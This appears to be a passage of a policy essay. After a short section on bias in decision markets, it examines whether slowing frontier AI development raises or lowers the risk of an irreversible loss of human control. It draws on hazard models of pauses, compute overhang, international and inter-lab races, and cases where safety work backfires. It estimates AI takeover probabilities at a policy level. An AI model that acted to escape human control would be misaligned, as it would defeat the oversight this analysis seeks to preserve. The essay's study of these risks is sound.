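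Promising to follow the market does not solve the problem. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers will toss the coin with the higher price, pay $1 for heads, and refund bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice on present evidence, but a bet on B is safer for a trader who expects everyone to learn which way B lands before the market closes. If B always lands tails, its price will fall below A's and the trader will get a refund. Bolton Bailey ran a market like this, and traders priced B far above A. Dynomight also proves that no payout scheme can guarantee honest bids when the organisers cancel bets below some price.

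Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that such prices are misleading, but argues that the bias arises only if new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. In Bailey's market the truth came out a day before the close, and the final prices were right. Hanson proposes letting insiders trade and announcing the decision time just beforehand. If the timing is uncertain, he would hold a new market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. These remedies seem workable for a company board, but a regulator may find it harder to let its own staff bet on its decisions, or to show that nobody involved knows more than the market.

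Randomisation is more reliable. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests rolling two dice and, if both show one, letting a coin toss decide the policy. Forecasts conditional on that toss measure the policy's effect, because the toss doesn't depend on the regulator's reasons. But a bet conditional on either result would count only once in 72 times, so traders would have little reason to research it. A regulator already planning to introduce the rule in randomly chosen regions can more simply ask for forecasts of harm in the chosen regions and in the others, before announcing which are which.

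## Would slowing frontier AI help or harm?

Nobody can run a randomized trial on the pace of AI development, so anyone deciding whether to slow frontier AI, the most capable systems, has to rely on models, judgement and whatever evidence the companies release. In other respects the choice resembles the one about the safety rule. Slowing down might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also let less careful developers take the lead or expose people to dangerous systems for longer.

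### What the proposals would do

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for American regulation:

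1. Pause improvements to frontier models, for example by making companies use all their computing power ("compute") to serve customers.
2. Set minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%.
3. Bar companies from using a model for AI research until some months after they finish training it, perhaps nine.
4. Cap the existential risk that each company may create, for example at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

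Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable but supports legal speed limits, including one that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors.

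These measures differ greatly in strength. The table gives median estimates from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), except for the last row, which is a rough estimate from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| A 14-day waiting period for each new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
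| A 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same milestones |
| A 15% cap on the compute used to make models more capable | About a year |

A delay of a few days can do little good or harm, so the important question is what a delay of a year or more would do.

Speed limits also require a way to measure capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Companies would agree not to pass a given level until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and called loss an excellent research tool that has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage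 in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a company could keep within a limit on loss while making its models more capable.

### Effects in both directions

The main argument for delay is that safety researchers would have more time before the most dangerous systems arrive. A counterargument is that existing systems would stay in use longer before better ones replaced them.

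Companies and governments would probably keep building data centres during a slowdown. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could allow very fast development if the agreement collapsed. Critics call this unused capacity a compute overhang.

Slowing might also let rivals gain ground. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that catching up would take China about a year if American companies stopped, longer than the current lead, because China learns so much from their work. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that halting and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder, and sees more promise in adjusting the speed of development as conditions change.

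### A pause when safety research achieves nothing

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines safety research, exposure and growing compute in one model, and represents the rival by a limit on how long development may be delayed. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard, or chance per month, is:

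λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard, the monthly danger of operating a model with capability F. k(F) is the step hazard, the danger of each unit of progress to a stronger model, and v is the speed of that progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards by the same proportion.

If a lab moves at half the speed, it spends twice as long at each level of capability, which doubles its total state hazard. Its total step hazard stays the same because it still passes through the same levels. Without safety knowledge, steadily slower progress therefore increases the total danger.

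Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, so H is ln 4, or about 1.386. About three quarters of that hazard comes in the last three months.

Now suppose that the lab pauses for 12 months at the start and that safety research achieves nothing. This looks like the worst case for a pause, but Gan finds that the risk falls:

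1. The lab's first model stays in use for 12 extra months, at a hazard of 0.00235 a month. This adds 0.0282.
2. Compute doubles every six months, so the lab resumes with four times as much. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the lab now moves twice as fast as it would have at the same level of capability, and is still about 35% faster near the end. It spends less time operating each of the later, more dangerous models, which saves 0.201.
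3. The step hazard does not change, because the lab covers the same distance.

The cumulative hazard is now 1.386 + 0.028 − 0.201 = 1.213, and the probability of catastrophe is about 70.3%, 4.7 percentage points lower than before. Because the lab partly catches up, it finishes only about five months late.

The timing of the pause matters because a later pause leaves a more capable and more dangerous model in use. A pause that starts in month 12.8 adds as much hazard as it avoids, and any later pause raises the risk. If the state hazard were the same at every capability level, a pause at any time would raise the risk because it would lengthen the whole period.

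This pause is beneficial because of the compute overhang, which critics give as a reason not to pause. That result assumes that the step hazard per month is proportional to speed. If faster progress gives developers less chance to notice problems, this hazard could rise more than proportionally.

Suppose instead that the monthly step hazard rises with the square of the speed, and that full speed still carries a 75% risk. With Gan's other assumptions unchanged, the faster catch-up adds about 0.287 to the cumulative hazard, and the pause raises the probability of catastrophe to about 78%. The pause switches from lowering the risk to raising it when the step hazard rises with speed to a power above about 1.6.

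### What if safety research works?

A pause does much more good if safety research is productive. Let m be the knowledge gained in a month, A the cumulative hazard still ahead and w the monthly hazard of standing still. If the lab later resumes exactly the path it would have followed, a month's pause reduces cumulative hazard by about:

mA − w

At the start, the benefit is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It turns negative at month 15.9, when the current model is dangerous and little later hazard is left to reduce. On these assumptions, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

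However, the 40% is an assumption. The AI Futures Project gave 75% as an example of the risk at full speed, and 40% as the risk under a good system of outside assessment. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and chose the productivity of safety research to match these figures, so that each month of research at the usual rate removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Because Gan fitted the model to these figures, its result is not evidence that a year of delay would help this much.

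The 75% figure is also a judgement. Gan mentions a forecasting group's estimate of a 25% chance of AI takeover by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%. If the earlier example started from 10% instead of 75%, and all the hazards shrank in proportion, a 12-month pause with useless safety research would still lower the risk, from 10% to 8.8%.

The type of slowdown matters more. The next table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the probability of catastrophe when Gan adjusts it to use a year of delay. A negative number means the rule increases the risk. Risk at full speed is 75% in every case.

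| Rule | Main scenario | Safety research a quarter as productive | Safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute | 58.6 | 15.3 | 63.2 |
| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety research | 54.8 | 20.8 | 55.3 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| Cap on monthly risk | 10.5 | −24.5 | 65.0 |
| Ban on using recent models for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 | 18.9 |

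The cap on monthly risk does worst when safety research is weak. It slows development late in the period, when the models in use are already dangerous, so the lab spends many extra months at that level of danger. Even if the risk in each month is low, the extra months can add up to a larger total risk.

The AI Futures Project wanted most of the delay to come late, because stronger AI could do more useful safety research. The last column supports that view if stronger AI is in fact more useful for this research. Late delay also looks better if knowledge from early models does not carry over to later ones. In the main scenario, the best time to begin a year's pause is at the start. If safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the knowledge from early models loses its value, the best time to begin the pause moves to month 9.2.

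Whether the cap raises or lowers risk can depend on what we hold constant. Suppose safety research is half as productive as in the main scenario. If we hold the full-speed risk at 75%, the cap raises it by 6.6 points. If we instead hold the danger of the models constant, weaker research raises the full-speed risk to 93.5%, and the cap lowers it to 88.1%. People who disagree about the cap may have different baselines in mind.

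Gan also assumes that assessors can measure the risk. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Under commercial pressure, a cap might therefore let companies carry on as before with official approval. It would then neither slow development nor accurately inform people about the danger.

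### Why standing still may not be safest

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner also separate the danger that comes from time passing from the danger that comes from progress, but for technology in general. They argue that faster growth can reduce the risk that a catastrophe ever happens, because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology and a richer society is willing to spend more on safety.

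A simple version shows why the safest speed is usually above zero. Suppose the state hazard is h a month, and the step hazard is k times the speed raised to a power z. Moving one unit takes 1/v months, so the total hazard is:

h/v + k × v^(z − 1)

If z is 1, the total keeps falling as speed increases, so faster is always safer. If z is 2, the total is lowest at a speed of √(h/k). For example, if h is 0.01 and k is 0.25, that speed is 0.2 units a month and the total hazard is 0.10. At half or double that speed, the total hazard is 0.125. As the speed approaches zero, the first term grows without limit, because people never leave the dangerous level.

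This reasoning assumes that the state hazard at each level is fixed, but in Gan's model it falls during a pause as safety knowledge grows. In the main scenario, even an endless pause at the start would add only 0.00235/0.086, or about 0.027, to the cumulative hazard. A longer early pause lowers the total risk, although customers would miss out on better services and a rival might overtake.

Whether stopping altogether is safest depends partly on whether researchers can keep making existing systems safer without building stronger ones. If they soon run out of things to learn from existing systems, a constant danger remains, and people have to develop stronger systems to escape it.

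Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers the question from the point of view of people already alive. If advanced AI could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing, some of them would die because of a delay. About 1% of people die each year, so on that assumption a year's delay would be roughly as bad for existing people as one percentage point of extinction risk. The five-month delay in the earlier example would lead to the deaths of about 0.4% of people, but it would reduce the risk by 4.7 points. A delay of several years that reduced the risk by only a point or two would look much worse. People who give great weight to future generations will accept more delay, because extinction would also prevent those generations from existing.

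Gan credits Bostrom with a model in which a later pause can be worth more because stronger systems help safety researchers. Bostrom also lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. Bostrom and Gan so agree on several mechanisms, and the best time to pause depends on how strong each one is and whose losses count.

### Rivals and races

The calculations so far follow a single developer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a country that is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. For both figures to hold, the follower must initially get 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, so it slows down as it closes the gap.

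If the follower keeps racing, a cap on monthly risk or a ban on using recent models for research makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the risk to the world. Both rules slow the leader late in the period, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. A government that measured only its own companies' risk would miss this increase, just as a regulator who counts accidents only at inspected sites misses accidents elsewhere.

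But slowing down would not necessarily help a rival. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing ahead might give China stronger models to steal. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead. Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage that should matter more as AI does more of the research.

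If both countries paused and each could detect cheating in time, neither would fall behind. In Gan's example, a country that broke such an agreement at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier. After two years of growth in compute, catching up would take less than six months. Each side therefore needs increasing monitoring to deter the other, and the agreement is worth keeping only until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. One plan from the AI Futures Project involves a five-year pause, which would require much better terms than those in the example.

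The answer therefore depends heavily on how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks a year or two would make a large difference. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead could last, and wants American companies to pause now as a signal to China while the two governments negotiate. If negotiations failed, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

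Companies in the same country also race one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize but would all lose everything in a catastrophe. When they race, they complete the period in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 4.1%. The improvement depends on the same assumed productivity of safety research, applied over several extra years.

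If only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost. Six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much by going faster.

The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, shows that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more companies shifts those resources toward speed. Gan likewise finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, if the industry's total hazard at a given research effort stays the same. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, every lab may put a smaller share of its compute into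 research, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan examines. A policy that slowed the leading companies but made it easier for new ones to enter could therefore lose some or all of its benefit.

In the same model, if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs would keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

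### Does AI safety work help at all?

The arguments about pacing also raise doubts about AI safety work in general. Holden Karnofsky, who has spent years funding such work, doubts that its chance of doing good is much better than even. If that chance is 55% and the possible gain and loss are equal, the work's expected value is a tenth of the possible gain. But if the loss would be 25% larger than the gain, the break-even probability rises from 50% to about 56%, and the expected value becomes negative.

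A funder cannot count on reducing this risk by supporting many projects, because projects that could all backfire by speeding up the same race would tend to succeed or fail together. A regulator with many independent rules could reduce its risk by spreading it across them.

Safety work can backfire. For example, a company founded to make AI safe may intensify competition, and Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field. He argues that a leading company can also raise standards, because its rivals copy safety practices that attract recruits and customers. He believes Anthropic's record supports this strategy. But nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, so the record does not show which effect was larger.

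Safety research may also make models more capable. Gan tests a case in which a fifth of safety compute has this effect. In that case, a pause that moves compute into safety research still lowers the risk, by 48.7 points instead of 54.8. The cap on monthly risk raises the risk by 23.9 points instead of lowering it by 10.5.

The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish their safety research, which would remove the advantage of disguising other work as safety research. But companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments, making the results less useful.

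Safety work could also do harm by reassuring people too much, as Westover fears, or through effects nobody has thought of, as DiGiovanni emphasises in the argument from unawareness. No one has measured how often either happens.

One response is to judge each type of work separately. If labs increase safety research by using compute that would otherwise serve customers, and keep developing at the same speed, the risk in Gan's model falls by 29 points in the main scenario and stays the same if the research achieves nothing. This policy is therefore less likely than a slowdown to increase the risk, although it can still do so if the research speeds up development. It may also reduce the risk much less. When the racing labs all put 25% of their compute into safety, the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under the common rule.

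### What evidence would change the sign?

The most useful thing to know would be how much danger safety research removes. If this research is a hundredth as productive as in Gan's main scenario, minimum shares of compute raise the risk from 75% to 79.6%, but if it is a quarter as productive, they lower the risk by about 15 percentage points. The break-even point is somewhere in between, so someone can think the main scenario is much too optimistic and still expect this kind of slowdown to help, as long as no rival takes advantage of it.

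A lab needs more confidence to promise both a low monthly risk and a short delay. In Gan's example, without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. To meet the cap, the lab must halve the hazard 5.8 times. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so meeting the cap takes about 17 months. The lab has at most 30 months, made up of 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as in the main scenario, or no policy can keep both promises.

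A workable plan needs slightly more than this minimum. If the lab spends the first year on safety research and then repeats the original path, still using its spare compute for safety, a productivity of 0.69 is enough to bring the risk to about 8%. Customers receive nothing during that first year and lose 13% of the value of their services over five years.

Researchers could learn something about how productive safety research is by testing whether safety methods developed on one generation of models work on the next. If the methods keep working, early delay looks better. If they repeatedly fail, more of the delay should come later, or researchers should lower their estimate of what safety research achieves.

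Researchers could also check whether a large jump in capability produces more unexpected behaviour than several smaller jumps that add up to the same gain. If it does, a pause followed by a rapid catch-up is more dangerous than the main scenario implies, and any slowdown should include limits on how fast companies may resume. Evidence on how much followers learn from the leader would help show whether slowing the leader also slows the followers.

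Some of the evidence about speed already exists, but outsiders cannot see much of it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

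Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. Such figures could help a government judge how close a company is to the late stage at which a pause would add danger, and check whether the company is obeying a limit. They do not measure how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.
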